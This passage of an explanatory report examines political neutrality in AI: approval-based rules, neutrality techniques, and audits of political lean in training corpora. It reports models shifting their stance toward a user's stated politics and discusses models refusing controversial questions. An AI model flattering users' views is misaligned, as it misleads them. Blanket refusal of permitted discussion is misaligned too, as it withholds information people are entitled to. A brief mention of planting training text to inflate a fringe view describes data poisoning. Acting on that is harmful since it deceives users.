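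A later version of the rule reaches B without any tolerance. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, begin by discarding every answer that could be improved on for one side at no cost to the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, $P$. From these they choose the one with the smallest gap:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a \in P} |s_1(a) - s_2(a)|,$$

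where $s_1(a)$ and $s_2(a)$ are the two sides' approval of answer $a$. C drops out because B beats it on both sides. A and B stay, since each is better for one side, and B wins with a gap of 2 points against A's 40. The rule still puts equality ahead of total approval. If B didn't exist, C would beat A, even though A would have more supporters overall if the two sides were equally large.

Stray and colleagues tested this rule with 7,434 participants on 20 American disputes over values, such as abortion and gun control. Some answers were models' default replies, some argued for one side, and some gave each side a short paragraph and then acknowledged the trade-offs. The balanced answers did best under the rule on 60% of the issues. On average, people rated them less than 10% below answers that argued their own side, although conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion.

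On every issue, at least one answer averaged above 0.60 with both sides. Stray and colleagues describe this as high approval, which seems generous. On their scale, 0.5 is the midpoint between agreeing and disagreeing with "I approve of this AI response", and 0.75 is plain agreement, so 0.60 is nearer to indifference. Still, it is useful to know that opponents on abortion can put up with the same answer.

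A standard based on approval, unlike one based on accuracy, also lets people change the result by complaining. Psychologists have repeatedly found a "hostile media effect", in which people with strong views see even careful, balanced coverage as slanted against them. If one side is quicker to take offence, the answer with equal approval will favour that side. A party that knew about the rule could also tell its supporters to disapprove of everything until the answers moved in its favour.

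### Who counts as a side

All of this assumes that somebody has divided people into sides. Stray and colleagues do it separately for each issue, using a standard survey question. For abortion, one side wants it legal in all or most cases and the other wants it illegal in all or most cases. This is better than sorting everyone into liberals and conservatives, because many of their participants held mixed views, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the liberal–conservative divide. But the choice of question still matters, because if the survey had asked about a ban after 15 weeks, many people who want abortion legal early in pregnancy would have changed sides, and a different answer might have won.

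Counting the sides equally also gives a small side disproportionate influence. If 95% of people hold one view and 5% hold the other, each member of the minority has 19 times the weight of a member of the majority. Stray and colleagues see an advantage in this, since minorities often have less power, but it makes qualifying as a side very valuable. They suggest choosing a number of sides, $k$, and guaranteeing representation to any sufficiently like-minded group that makes up at least $1/k$ of the population. With four sides, a group would need a quarter of the population, so most religious and ethnic minorities would have no guarantee. Stray had earlier warned that surveys may be practical for only three to five groups, and that someone could plant text in the training data to make a fringe view look popular.

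### False balance

The threshold is meant to depend on how many people hold a view, not on how good the view is. This invites the charge of false balance, or presenting a weak case as though it were as well supported as a strong one. Stray thinks it would be tiresome for a model to hedge about the shape of the earth with everyone, but that it should include the best flat-earth arguments when the user believes them or when an important policy depends on the question. He hopes the arguments for a round earth will then prove more convincing.

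People also complain of false balance when they simply dislike the other side. One participant in the study by Stray and colleagues rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". Whether the state should pay for private schooling is partly a question of values, and plenty of people favour it, so an answer that includes their reasons needn't mislead anyone. An answer about the driving charge would mislead people about the evidence if it gave each forecast one paragraph without mentioning that researchers split nine to one. That answer should report the split but keep the minority's arguments, because cutting them would leave the user knowing less.

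From 1949, the Fairness Doctrine required licensed American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. *AI's Political Architecture* cites the criticism that this kind of neutrality gives fringe views equal airtime, and the widespread belief that many broadcasters responded by avoiding controversy altogether. A developer who fears complaints about balance could similarly have its model refuse to discuss controversial issues.

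Stray and colleagues expect that equal approval would push models towards the truth, because people object when the other side's arguments are misleading. They deliberately chose disputes about values and leave this question for future work. Their expectation is plausible where the two sides know different things and can catch each other's errors. But where one side sincerely believes something false, its members will disapprove of the correction, and their disapproval will count in full under the rule.

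### Separating preference from accuracy

The computational social scientist David Rozado and the psychologist Philip Tetlock would measure a model's leanings and its respect for evidence separately. They set out the idea in a proposal on the funding site Manifund, *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*. "Viewpoint preference" (VP) is a tendency to describe some views, people or institutions more favourably than others, whether or not the facts justify it. "Epistemic integrity" (EI) combines several abilities: testing hypotheses impartially, weighing evidence, recalling facts, making well-calibrated forecasts and stating other people's views without caricature. They then define ideological bias as

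$$IB = VP \times (1 - EI).$$

Suppose a model praises left-wing politicians more warmly than right-wing ones, giving it a VP of 0.4. Its bias is 0.1 if its EI is 0.75, and 0.3 if its EI is only 0.25. The idea is that a preference is less suspect in a model that follows the evidence, since it may speak worse of one politician because that politician lies more.

A model with no preference scores zero, however inaccurate it is. Rozado and Tetlock accept this because they regard bias and inaccuracy as different faults, and anyone who reads both scores will see the inaccuracy. A model with perfect integrity also scores zero, whatever it prefers, which is harder to accept. Such a model could make no factual errors, forecast superbly, be able to state every side's case, and still urge every user to vote for the party that would ban abortion. Its knowledge of medicine and law can't settle how to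 weigh a fetus against a woman's freedom. The model would score zero for ideological bias, but most supporters of abortion rights would reasonably call it biased.

The separation is also harder to maintain when a factual claim is itself partisan. To measure recall, somebody has to write an answer key. Suppose many supporters of a losing party believe that fraud decided an election, and the key lists that claim as false. A model that agrees with the key scores higher on integrity, but those supporters will say that whoever wrote the key has presented a political preference as a fact. Even if the key is correct, the score won't persuade them, because they reject the key used to calculate it.

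Rozado and Tetlock partly avoid this with "turnabout tests", which change only the political cue and keep the evidence the same. A model might assess the same research design twice, once with a result that pleases the left and once with one that pleases the right. If it finds more flaws in one version, it is applying a double standard, and this can be detected without knowing which result is true. In a 2026 update on Manifund, Rozado reports that thirty models were fairly good at ignoring an author's politics when judging nonpolitical work, but showed larger left-leaning asymmetries when the evidence itself had a political framing. Loi's *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes a related fault found in an exploratory audit of two chat models: the views the models associated with a source affected how they rated its argument.

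These tests fit a common complaint about biased referees, and they are probably the most useful part of the framework. But they don't detect a model that is equally gullible about both sides' evidence. The cue can also be relevant, since a reader has some reason to check a lobby group's figures more carefully than a statistics office's.

### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues think full neutrality is impossible and offer eight techniques as partial substitutes. Four apply to a single reply, three to a whole system and one to all the systems people use. In the table, $M$ is a model, $x$ is a user's request and $M(x)$ is the reply. The last column lists where each technique falls short in their comparison of usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control.

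| Technique | Formal condition | In plain words | Falls short on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | $M(x)=\emptyset$ | The model gives no answer | Usefulness, control |
| Avoidance | $\operatorname{dist}(M(x),\{y^*\})>k$ | The reply is related to the question but far enough in meaning from a direct answer, $y^*$ | Clarity, control |
| Reasonable pluralism | $M(x)=\{y_i\}_{i=1}^{m}$ | The reply contains all $m$ reasonable viewpoints | Safety, clarity |
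| Output transparency | $M(x)=\{y_i,b(i)\}$ | The reply may be slanted but includes a description of its slant | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | $M(x \mid K)\approx M(x \mid L)$ | Changing details about the user or the political topic hardly changes the reply | Control |
| Reflective neutrality | For each user $U_j$, use $M_j$ | Each user gets a model that shares their bias | Safety, fairness |
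| System transparency | $M_i, B(i)$ | The developer publishes a description of the model's bias | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | $\operatorname{Var}(\{M_i(x)\}_{i=1}^{n})>k$ | The available models differ enough from one another | Safety, clarity |

Refusal is easy to understand, but it could prevent members of a minority from learning their rights, and a model that refuses only one side's questions is biased. Avoidance gives the user a little more information. A model asked what share of the budget should go to schools might reply that schools serve children from 5 to 18. If it mentioned instead that the current share is 30%, some readers would take that as an endorsement of 30%. Pluralism gives the user far more information, but the answers are long and may create false balance, and the developer must decide which views are reasonable. Fisher and colleagues take the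 term "reasonable" from the philosopher John Rawls, who left it vague on purpose. Labelling a slanted reply is more honest than hiding the slant, but Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can sway even people who know about the bias.

Uniform neutrality does best in the table, falling short only on control. But the condition is weaker than it looks, because a model that told every user to vote for the same party would meet it by giving liberals and conservatives the same reply. Fisher and colleagues admit that uniform replies can still be slanted. They also apply the condition to topics, so a model should express similar sentiment about Trump and Obama. This rules out crude favouritism but assumes that the two presidents deserve similar sentiment.

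Reflective neutrality, in which a model adapts its stance to the user's politics, is close to the opposite of uniform neutrality, and calling it neutrality is a stretch. Its defenders can say that it leaves users in charge and doesn't impose the developer's politics on anyone. But it also gives people fewer chances to discover that they are wrong. Models already adapt in this way to some extent without being designed to. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that they shift their stance towards the user's politics, most consistently when the user states an ideology. A developer aiming for uniform neutrality has to train this behavior out, while one aiming for reflective neutrality might encourage it.

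To make systems more transparent, Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would show a model's economic and social leanings, with separate versions for different countries and languages. Governments could require such labels, as they do for food, but Fisher and colleagues worry that a ruling party might then demand a line showing how much the model supports the current leader. It would be safer for independent civil-society groups to write the labels, but these groups have little money and no power to make companies cooperate.

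Neutrality through diversity resembles a free press, where readers can choose among partisan newspapers. A civil libertarian may prefer it to any rule for individual models. Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on Woke AI* asks why a chatbot should face a stricter neutrality standard than traditional media when Europeans routinely read newspapers that tell them how to vote. But the formal condition doesn't guarantee a balanced market, because variance measures how spread out the models are and stays the same if every model moves equally far to the left. Stray adds that a widely used model still needs good defaults even if partisan products exist, because its developer can't foresee every controversy in every country.

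A developer can use different techniques for different questions. Fisher and colleagues sketch a decision tree that starts with whether the user wants information or an opinion. "Where can I vote?" gets a direct answer. So does "Should we have slavery?", because hardly anyone disputes the answer. A question about gun control gets the main viewpoints, and "Who is the best president?" gets a partial or evasive reply because there are too many candidates to cover fairly. A developer can choose among the six baselines in much the same way. Accuracy suits questions of fact, even-handedness suits requests for help with an argument, and equal approval suits disputes over values.

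Classifying questions is as hard here as it is in a behaviour specification. Fisher and colleagues concede that "Is climate change caused by human activity?" is difficult to classify with their tree, which has a separate branch for contested facts. The question belongs on that branch if "contested" means that many voters disagree. If it means that the relevant scientists disagree, the question doesn't belong there and the model should answer yes. A developer therefore needs to choose a baseline for "contested" before it can use any of the other baselines.

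## Auditing a training corpus for political lean

A developer who has chosen a baseline still needs to know how far the training text departs from it. Nobody can read billions of documents, so an auditor draws a sample, uses software to label the politics of each document, and counts the labels. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* for OLMo, Pythia and Falcon, three families of models whose developers publish their training text. They have since revised the audit with newer corpora and classifiers. Their implicit baseline is an equal number of left-leaning and right-leaning documents. A corpus could fail that standard and still match the balance of what people publish or what voters believe.

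### Sampling and sorting

Dolma, the main corpus behind OLMo 2, takes up 22.4 terabytes. Ceron and colleagues drew documents from it by reservoir sampling. In this method, a program fills a list with the first $N$ documents, then adds each later document, number $n$, with probability $N/n$, replacing one chosen at random from the list. Every document has the same chance of ending up in the sample, and the program doesn't have to hold the whole corpus in memory. A sample of 100,000 documents came out 4.1% left and 1.5% right, and a sample of 200,000 came out 4.3% and 1.6%. Sampling error therefore matters little, and the serious errors come from the labelling.

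An AI model labels each document left, right or neutral. Neutral covers both political writing without a clear lean and text unrelated to politics. The revised audit uses two models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. If one labels a document neutral and the other labels it left or right, the left or right label is used. If one labels it left and the other right, Gemma's label is used.

The instructions to these models define left as a bias towards "Democratic/progressive viewpoints" and right as a bias towards "Republican/conservative" ones. They also list "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one, although "estate tax" is the tax's legal name in the United States. The models might therefore rate a dry guide to inheritance law slightly further left for using the legal term.

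### More left than right in every corpus

In the revised audit, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every corpus, by ratios from 1.66 to 6.28. The higher ratios are in the post-training data. The counts for OLMo 2, from the first version of the audit, follow the same pattern:

| Text used for OLMo 2 | Documents sampled | Left | Right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma (main pretraining) | 299,915 | 12,790 | 4,644 | 2.8 |
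| Dolmino (late pretraining, stricter quality filter) | 200,000 | 10,537 | 3,374 | 3.1 |
| Example answers | 193,447 | 2,863 | 242 | 11.8 |
| Preference data | 313,609 | 5,792 | 920 | 6.3 |

Only about 6% of the Dolma sample and about 2% of the post-training data have any political lean. The ratio of 11.8 is therefore based on 242 right-leaning documents, so a modest number of labelling mistakes could change it a lot.

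Some of the "left" documents in post-training data may be examples of an assistant turning down offensive requests. When Ceron and colleagues grouped the political documents by topic, one group had the keywords "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respect", which suggest such refusals. Some conservatives would call these replies left-leaning, though the people who wrote them may have considered them good manners.

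The web addresses in the OLMo 2 corpora give some idea of where the imbalance comes from. Left-leaning documents came more often from established newspapers, especially The Guardian and HuffPost, and right-leaning ones more often from blogs and forums. In Dolmino, which the developers had filtered more strictly for quality, highly ranked news outlets supplied 14% of the left-leaning documents and 1% of the right-leaning ones. Prominent right-leaning sources there included Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research. A conservative could fairly complain that this text represents the right through weaker sources than the left, such as creationist sites rather than newspapers, and the ratio of 3.1 doesn't capture that difference.

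### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

An auditor can try to adjust the counts for labelling errors. *Precision* is the share of documents labelled left that really are left. *Recall* is the share of really left documents that the classifier labels left. If it labels $n$ documents left, the estimated true number is

$$n \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

Multiplying by precision removes the false finds, and dividing by recall puts back the documents the classifier missed.

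Ceron and colleagues measured Gemma's precision and recall on American news articles that human experts had labelled. Precision was 0.865 for left-leaning articles and 0.871 for right-leaning ones, while recall was 0.502 and 0.681. Gemma missed about half of the left-leaning articles and about a third of the right-leaning ones, mostly by labelling them neutral.

In the sample from Dolma 3, the corpus behind the newer OLMo 3, the two models together labelled 18,196 documents left and 10,260 right, a ratio of 1.77. Adjusting for Gemma's precision and recall gives about 31,400 left and 13,100 right, a ratio of 2.4. This overcorrects, because Qwen catches some documents that Gemma misses. Using the pair's combined precision and recall gives a ratio of about 2.2 or 2.3, which suggests that the audit understates the surplus of left-leaning text.

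The adjustment is only an illustration, because precision depends on the share of neutral text in the collection. Suppose a classifier catches 70 of every 100 left-leaning documents and wrongly flags 5 of every 100 neutral ones. On a test set with 100 of each, 70 of the 75 documents it flags are left-leaning, a precision of 93%. In a corpus with 100 left-leaning documents and 1,900 neutral ones, it correctly flags 70 and wrongly flags 95, so its precision drops to 42%. The experts' test set was 39% neutral, while the corpora are overwhelmingly neutral. The pair of models recognised only 86% of the neutral test articles.

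These false positives can also skew the ratio of left to right. The older classifier, which produced the OLMo 2 counts, labelled 14.1% of neutral test articles left and 5.5% right. In a corpus made up only of such articles, it would have reported 2.6 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, close to the 2.8 it reported for Dolma. Most of Dolma's neutral documents are probably easier to recognise than those articles, since Ceron and colleagues sorted neutral documents by topic and found mainly casual conversation, programming, arithmetic and the like. But nobody knows how many of the flagged 6% are mistakes. To find out, people would have to label a few hundred documents from the corpus, both flagged and unflagged.

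Counting publishers instead of reading documents avoids part of this problem. Ceron and colleagues called a news outlet left-leaning if the experts had marked more of its articles left than right. In Dolma 3, 1.09% of documents came from left-leaning outlets and 0.20% from right-leaning ones, so left-leaning outlets supplied about 85% of the documents from outlets with a known lean. But 74 of the 94 outlets on the list (79%) are left-leaning by this rule. In the first version of the audit, weighting the outlets to undo that imbalance reduced the left-leaning share to between 59% and 65%, depending on the corpus.

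The right share to use depends on the baseline. The unweighted share describes the text the model is trained on. The weighted share compares a typical left-leaning outlet with a typical right-leaning one, which removes any part of the imbalance that already existed in the American press. The left leads on both measures, so it is hard to attribute the whole finding to the classifier. The size of the lead is much less certain than a figure with two decimal places implies.

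### From documents to positions

A left-right count doesn't reveal what the documents argue for. Ceron and colleagues therefore had an AI model mark whether each political document supported or opposed eight broad policies, and computed a score for each policy:

$$\text{stance} = \frac{\text{support} - \text{oppose}}{\text{support} + \text{oppose}}.$$

The score is 1 if every document with a stance supports the policy, −1 if every one opposes it, and 0 if they split evenly. These are the results for two of the OLMo 2 datasets, with the scores worked out from the published counts:

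| Policy | Support in Dolma | Oppose in Dolma | Score in Dolma | Score in preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 1,513 | 376 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, minority protections) | 4,219 | 1,137 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Larger welfare state | 1,427 | 438 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Open foreign policy | 859 | 534 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Law and order | 1,310 | 1,774 | −0.15 | −0.22 |
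| Restrictive migration policy | 413 | 588 | −0.17 | −0.36 |
| Free-market economic policy | 681 | 2,134 | −0.52 | −0.55 |
| Restrictive public finances | 363 | 1,289 | −0.56 | −0.78 |

The lean varies widely by topic, which a single ratio for the whole corpus hides. On migration, 41% of the Dolma documents that take a side support tighter limits, so a model trained on them is exposed to many arguments for restriction. On the environment, four in five documents are on one side.

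Another audit, *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), covers 15 topics in C4, an older web corpus. It finds strong progressive leanings on abortion, gender equality and gay rights but a rough balance on economic topics. In Dolma, by contrast, documents against free-market policy outnumber those in favour by three to one. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the corpora, topics and labelling methods differ, but they make it risky to tell a developer that the web as a whole leans left on economics.

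### Does the model follow the data?

Ceron and colleagues also asked the models about 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires, in many wordings. They scored the answers with the same kind of formula, using agreement and disagreement in place of support and opposition. The correlation between the data's scores and the models' scores was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Even base models mostly leaned in the same directions as their training text, though weakly, because their answers changed with the wording of the question.

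The correlation of 0.88 is based on only eight policies. If those were independent observations, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.98.

The wording of the policies also pushes the figure up. Left-leaning text and left-leaning models both score above zero on policies such as a larger welfare state and below zero on policies such as tighter migration. Suppose a corpus leans left by 0.5 on all eight policies, four that the left supports and four that it opposes. In each group of four, a model leans left by 0.2 on two policies and by 0.8 on the other two, for reasons unrelated to the corpus. The correlation is still 0.86. The published figure is therefore good evidence that data and models lean the same way on most issues, but weak evidence that a stronger lean in the data produces a stronger lean in the model.

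In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) covered more issues, using 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights. They searched five open corpora for documents that mentioned a case's keywords, had an AI model rate how far each document supported the court's decision, and asked eight chatbots about the same cases. The answers from two versions of OLMo correlated at 0.57 and 0.63 with the views in Dolma, their training corpus. These correlations are lower than 0.88 but more reliable, because they cover more issues. The models' answers mostly showed no significant correlation with the opinions of Americans surveyed on the same cases.

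Neither study can establish that the text caused the lean. The corpora are so similar that a model's opinions correlate with those in text it may never have been trained on. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI keeps secret, matched three of the open corpora better than it matched any group of survey respondents. The same label can also cover different topics. Ceron and colleagues found that the questionnaire statements on open foreign policy were mostly about the European Union, while the documents were mostly about the Middle East, Russia and Ukraine, and American trade. A model could match both sets of opinions without having learned one from the other.

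### Labellers with leanings of their own

These audits all use language models to measure the text that language models learn from, so a political lean in the labelling model may bias the audit. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small open models on tweets about abortion, 67.5% of which human labellers had marked as opposed to it. Under plain instructions, the models marked only 27.9% to 43.9% as opposed, because they labelled many of the opposing tweets neutral. An auditor who relied on them would conclude that the text was much less conservative than it is. Ceron and colleagues' larger classifiers make the opposite mistake and miss more left-leaning text than right-leaning text, so an auditor can't assume that the error always runs in the same direction.

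A total can be correct even when many of the individual labels are wrong. One of Kotte's models estimated that 43.0% of a set of tweets were hate speech, the same figure as the human labellers. But it had missed nearly a third of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged nearly a quarter of the others, and these errors cancelled out, at about 68 tweets each in a set of 500. Such an estimate is good enough for someone who only wants a percentage, but not for someone balancing a corpus, who needs to know which documents to drop or repeat.

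The choice of labeller can also determine the result. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models label text for 37 tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. With the strongest models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. Classifying ideology was among the worst tasks. A researcher free to choose the model and the wording of the instructions could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect. A partisan auditor could likewise try different models and instructions until a corpus looked as slanted, or as fair, as a client wanted. Publishing the model and the instructions before looking at the corpus would make this much harder. Baumann and colleagues also found that 100 human labels used alone protected against false positives better than 100,000 AI labels.

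AI labels are still useful for some purposes. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compares human and AI labels of news articles. It finds that on partisan topics the two agree on the direction of an effect, but models without extra training on human labels exaggerate its size. This fits the evidence on training corpora, which looks more solid on the direction of their political lean than on its size.

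The left-right axis is also a problem outside the United States. A classifier with American definitions may label a British Conservative who defends the National Health Service as a Democrat. In some countries another axis matters more. *Read Between the Lines* (2025), a test built on news from Bangladesh, sorts articles as government-leaning, neutral or critical of the government.

### State media in the training text

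That axis matters for much of the world's text because some governments write a good deal of it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, for text from the Chinese government. They looked for documents that shared long runs of words with any of about 531,000 newspaper articles traced to government scripts, or about 199,000 from an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. Matching phrases doesn't require anyone to judge what counts as left or right, so this audit avoids most of the labelling problem.

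The 3.1 million matches made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on which leader or institution was named. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site, so an auditor who checked only web addresses would have missed most of them.

Waight and colleagues found that Chinese documents matching state phrasing outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1 and those from the Chinese company Baidu by about 16 to 1. They didn't rank every source, and most of the matches are copies of state phrasing on other people's sites. Zuckerman goes beyond this finding in *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party* by writing that state media supplied far more of the Chinese documents than any other source did.

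They also ran an experiment, which gives better evidence of cause than any correlation. They took Llama 2, an open model from Meta trained on little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on either news scripted by the Chinese government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web pages. Then they asked the original and retrained models about Chinese politics. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to the government, but scripted news had the largest effect. After pretraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the model retrained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

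So political text in pretraining can change a model's politics, and the amount needed is small. But the model was trained on the scripted articles in one block at the end, whereas in a real corpus they are scattered among many millions of other documents. Waight and colleagues say they don't know how closely their procedure resembles a company's. The experiment also doesn't show that an ordinary surplus of left-leaning newspaper articles has as strong an effect as scripted text, which keeps repeating the same phrases.

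### The corpora nobody outside can read

These audits cover only open corpora, but the best-known chatbots are trained on closed ones. Xu and colleagues note that many commercial developers don't disclose even the size or sources of their training text. Vance's complaint was mainly about these developers' models. Neither Vance nor the companies' defenders can cite a count of left-leaning and right-leaning documents in the training text of Claude, ChatGPT or Grok. It is reasonable to guess that the closed corpora resemble the open ones, since developers all draw heavily on the public web, but licensed newspapers and private filters could shift the balance either way.

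Outsiders can test whether a model's training text includes particular passages. Waight and colleagues took 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media, gave commercial models the first ten words and checked whether they supplied the rest. The models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web text. This is good evidence that the companies' training text includes state-scripted material. The test can't measure how much of this material there is, or how much criticism of the government the training text also contains.

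Auditing a corpus requires access to its text. Xu and colleagues want developers to publish a datasheet listing the sources, filters and known biases of each corpus, and want laws that require independent audits. Developers may object that a full list would help their competitors and invite copyright claims. Letting an auditor draw a random sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the counts would address much of that objection. Ceron and colleagues needed about a day on a single graphics processor to label 100,000 documents, so a company could audit a sample of its own corpus in a weekend.

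## Filtering, reweighting and rewriting the training text

A developer who finds more left-leaning than right-leaning text in a corpus can drop some documents, repeat others or rewrite them. Developers already do all of this for other reasons, such as to remove spam and abuse. Researchers have studied the side effects for years and have repeatedly found that a filter aimed at one property of a text also responds to others.

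### Blocklists and toxicity filters

To build C4, Google's engineers dropped every page that contained a word on a public blocklist of obscene and offensive terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) found that the list had removed about 42% of the documents in African American English but only about 6% of those in white American English. The list was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, though many of those pages were inoffensive. By using it, the engineers in effect accepted losing these pages in order to remove the obscene ones.

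A list of political words would do similar damage, since "abortion" appears in medical textbooks and court rulings as well as campaign speeches. Even a blocklist with a narrow target can remove a lot of text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes one meant to keep knowledge useful for biological weapons out of a model. The blocklist removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining, which is more than the share of Dolma 3 that has any political lean. Filtering also reduced the models' general knowledge somewhat, though less when a second check followed the blocklist.

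A toxicity filter replaces the list with a classifier trained on examples that people have labelled abusive or harmless. The labellers therefore influence whether the filter treats "illegal aliens" as an insult or a legal term. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models on differently filtered text. Models trained without toxic text produced less of it, but were worse at recognising it and did worse on standard tests. A model that has seen few partisan smears may likewise be worse at recognising them.

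Dropping whole documents is also imprecise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports an attempt to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping related biology. Models can learn from short passages inside otherwise harmless documents, so a developer has to discard a lot of useful text to remove them all. Political opinions often appear in the same way, as a paragraph in a restaurant review or an aside in a history of the railways.

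### Quality classifiers and source weights

Quality classifiers, which score documents by their resemblance to approved examples, can favour text from some social groups, even though they look more neutral than a list of banned words. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and ran it on American high school newspapers. According to the summary in *AboutMe* (2024), the filter was more likely to approve text from wealthier, more educated and urban areas. Gururangan and colleagues also found that its scores didn't track factual reliability. The filter therefore rewarded a way of writing, and a developer couldn't defend that preference by saying the chosen text was more accurate.

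Later work extended this to other filters. *AboutMe* used people's descriptions of themselves on their websites, and found that filters favour some topics, and therefore people in some occupations, depending on which examples the developer had approved. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that most of the 16 filters it tested were more likely to keep white mainstream English than African American Language. According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), quality filters work mainly by removing bad text, not by finding text that resembles the approved examples. One classifier had learned an unintended preference for shorter passages. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that quality filters leave most toxic text in place.

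Quality filters may contribute to the surplus of left-leaning text, but they can't be the main cause. A conservative might suspect them of removing more writing by rural Americans and people without degrees, groups that now vote more Republican than average. But *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists RefinedWeb, Falcon's corpus, among those whose developers used no quality filter, and Ceron and colleagues still found 2.27 left-leaning documents there for each right-leaning one. Stricter filtering also has no consistent effect on this ratio. Compared with the main corpus, the more strictly filtered late-pretraining corpus has a slightly higher ratio for OLMo 2 and a slightly lower one for OLMo 3.

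Source weighting changes how often a model trains on each collection of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reports that GPT-3 went through English Wikipedia about 3.4 times during training but through less than half of its filtered web pages. On average, it trained on a passage from Wikipedia nearly eight times as often as a passage from the web. OpenAI had a good reason for this, since encyclopedias contain more facts per page than most websites. But anyone who thinks Wikipedia leans left has reason to care about that weight, even if nobody at OpenAI chose it for political reasons.

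### The arithmetic of equal counts

Developers could use the same tools to balance a corpus politically. In their sample of 473,837 documents from Dolma 3, Ceron and colleagues' classifiers marked 18,196 as left-leaning and 10,260 as right-leaning. To make the counts equal, a developer could drop the surplus of 7,936 documents, which as a share of the left-leaning ones is

$$\frac{18{,}196 - 10{,}260}{18{,}196} \approx 0.44.$$

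Alternatively, the developer could show right-leaning documents $18{,}196 / 10{,}260 \approx 1.77$ times as often, by using each one once and 77% of them a second time. Either change is small relative to the corpus, because the surplus is 1.7% of the sample. But dropping the surplus cuts the politically leaning share of the text from 6.0% to 4.4%, while repeating right-leaning documents raises it to 7.6%.

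The counts would be equal only according to the classifiers' labels, and the classifiers miss more left-leaning text than right-leaning text. If their error rates on human-labelled news articles also held in Dolma 3, the sample would actually contain about 25,600 left-leaning and 10,900 right-leaning documents. Only 83% of the documents marked left would be left-leaning, so dropping 7,936 of them would remove about 6,600 left-leaning documents. That would leave 19,000, or about 1.7 for each right-leaning one. The developer could therefore report equal counts when the imbalance was nearly as large as the audit first reported. The classifiers' error rates on web text are unknown, so the actual ratio could be higher or lower.

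A 5,000-word essay and a 50-word comment each count as one document, although the model learns far more from the essay.

### Why the counts should be equal

Equal numbers of documents from the left and the right have some appeal as a target, although the two sets differ in more than their politics. A developer can aim for equal numbers without deciding which side is right, and a conservative can fairly ask why a model should inherit the imbalance of the American press.

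Much of the political text in the corpora is about subjects that both left- and right-leaning documents cover, such as the workings of the federal government and relations with China. Beyond these, Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents concentrate on topics such as minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones on taxation, Christianity, gun laws and policing. Showing a model the right-leaning documents more often would therefore give it more text about gun laws but few extra conservative arguments about housing.

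The imbalance also varies by topic, so no single weight can correct it. In the older Dolma sample, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 2.8 to one. On migration, 413 documents supported tighter limits and 588 opposed them, while 1,513 supported more environmental protection and 376 opposed it. If the documents for tighter migration limits and against more environmental protection were all right-leaning, and a developer showed them to the model 2.8 times as often, support for migration limits would lead by about 1,160 to 588, but support for environmental protection would still lead by 1,513 to about 1,050. A developer could weight each topic separately, but would then have to choose the topics and decide which position on each is right-leaning.

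Repeating right-leaning documents to balance a corpus can also amplify poor sources. Creationist sites were among the prominent right-leaning sources in the late-pretraining corpus for OLMo 2, and repeating them gives a model more creationism without improving its conservative arguments. Licensing conservative newspapers and journals would probably do more for a conservative reader. Balancing can also make the text less accurate. If most documents about a vaccine correctly report that it is safe, including equal numbers for and against would misrepresent the evidence.

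Ceron and colleagues don't recommend equal counts. They argue that giving every opinion an equal chance could mean giving one to defences of Nazism, and that developers should document what a corpus contains so that others can trace its effects. Documentation is a sensible minimum, but it won't by itself satisfy someone who objects to those effects. Experiments are needed to find out whether changing the balance of a corpus would change a model's politics.

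### What partisan text does to a model

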